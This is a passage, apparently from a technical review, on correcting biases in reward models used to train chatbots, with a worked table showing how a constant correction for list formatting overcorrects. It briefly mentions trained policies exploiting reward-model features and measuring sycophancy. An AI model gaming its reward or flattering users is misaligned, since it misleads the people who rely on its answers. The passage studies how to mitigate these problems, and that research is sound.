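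Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged expressions of doubt, which take extra words and which reward models already tend to score lower. Fein and colleagues had found only a weak correlation between this reward model's scores and length, so there was also little length bias to remove.

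Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't rule out such side effects because, as the exponential tilt shows, the trained policy depends on the reference model as well as the reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a corrected reward model can have the same benchmark results in four cases, each with a different reference model, but produce different outcomes. Depending on the case, the policy improves, gets worse, or begins to exploit another feature.

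One paper that surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias recommends testing a correction through best-of-n sampling or a short training run, using at least two different starting models. It also recommends measuring the quality of the responses and any changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 works reported enough of this evidence to show that a correction had succeeded without side effects.

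### Removing a preference or making it depend on the prompt

Even a correction that leaves other features unaffected can get format wrong, because lists help some answers and not others. Suppose 80% of prompts ask for assembly instructions, where a list makes the answer 0.5 points better, and 20% ask for a letter of condolence, where a list makes it 0.5 points worse. The reward model overvalues lists by 0.3 points in both cases, so a list changes the score by +0.8 for instructions and −0.2 for letters. A correction that subtracts the average bonus, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.6, changes these values to +0.2 and −0.8, so the reward model now undervalues lists by 0.3 points in both cases.

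| Prompt | Correct bonus for a list | Original bonus | Bonus after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly instructions | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Letter of condolence | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The reward model now undervalues lists by 0.3 points on both prompts. Half of the 0.6 points subtracted was bias, and the other half was the average benefit of lists to readers. Subtracting only 0.3 would have been right, but developers can't work out that number from the reward scores without evidence of what people prefer.

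A constant correction works here only because the bias is the same for both prompts. If the reward model gave every list a bonus of 0.5, its scores would be right for the instructions and 1 point too high for the letter. Subtracting 1 point from every list's score would correct the letter but penalise useful lists in the instructions.

Explicit requests about format make correction harder. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for any list and also subtracts 0.3 if the prompt bans lists. Subtracting 0.5 from the score of every response with a list removes the bonus but keeps the 0.3 penalty, which is what developers want. Changing the network is riskier, because removing information about lists from an early layer may leave later layers unable to detect whether a response obeys the request. Huang and colleagues included IFEval among eight benchmarks for their trained chatbots, but an average over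 all eight can't show whether the chatbots followed requests about format.

Developers could make the correction depend on the prompt by fitting a separate regression for each kind of request, or by learning an adjustment for each response, as one of the sparse-autoencoder methods does. Either approach would need examples showing when a list is better and when prose is. Retraining the reward model would need the same kind of examples, though a small correction might need fewer.
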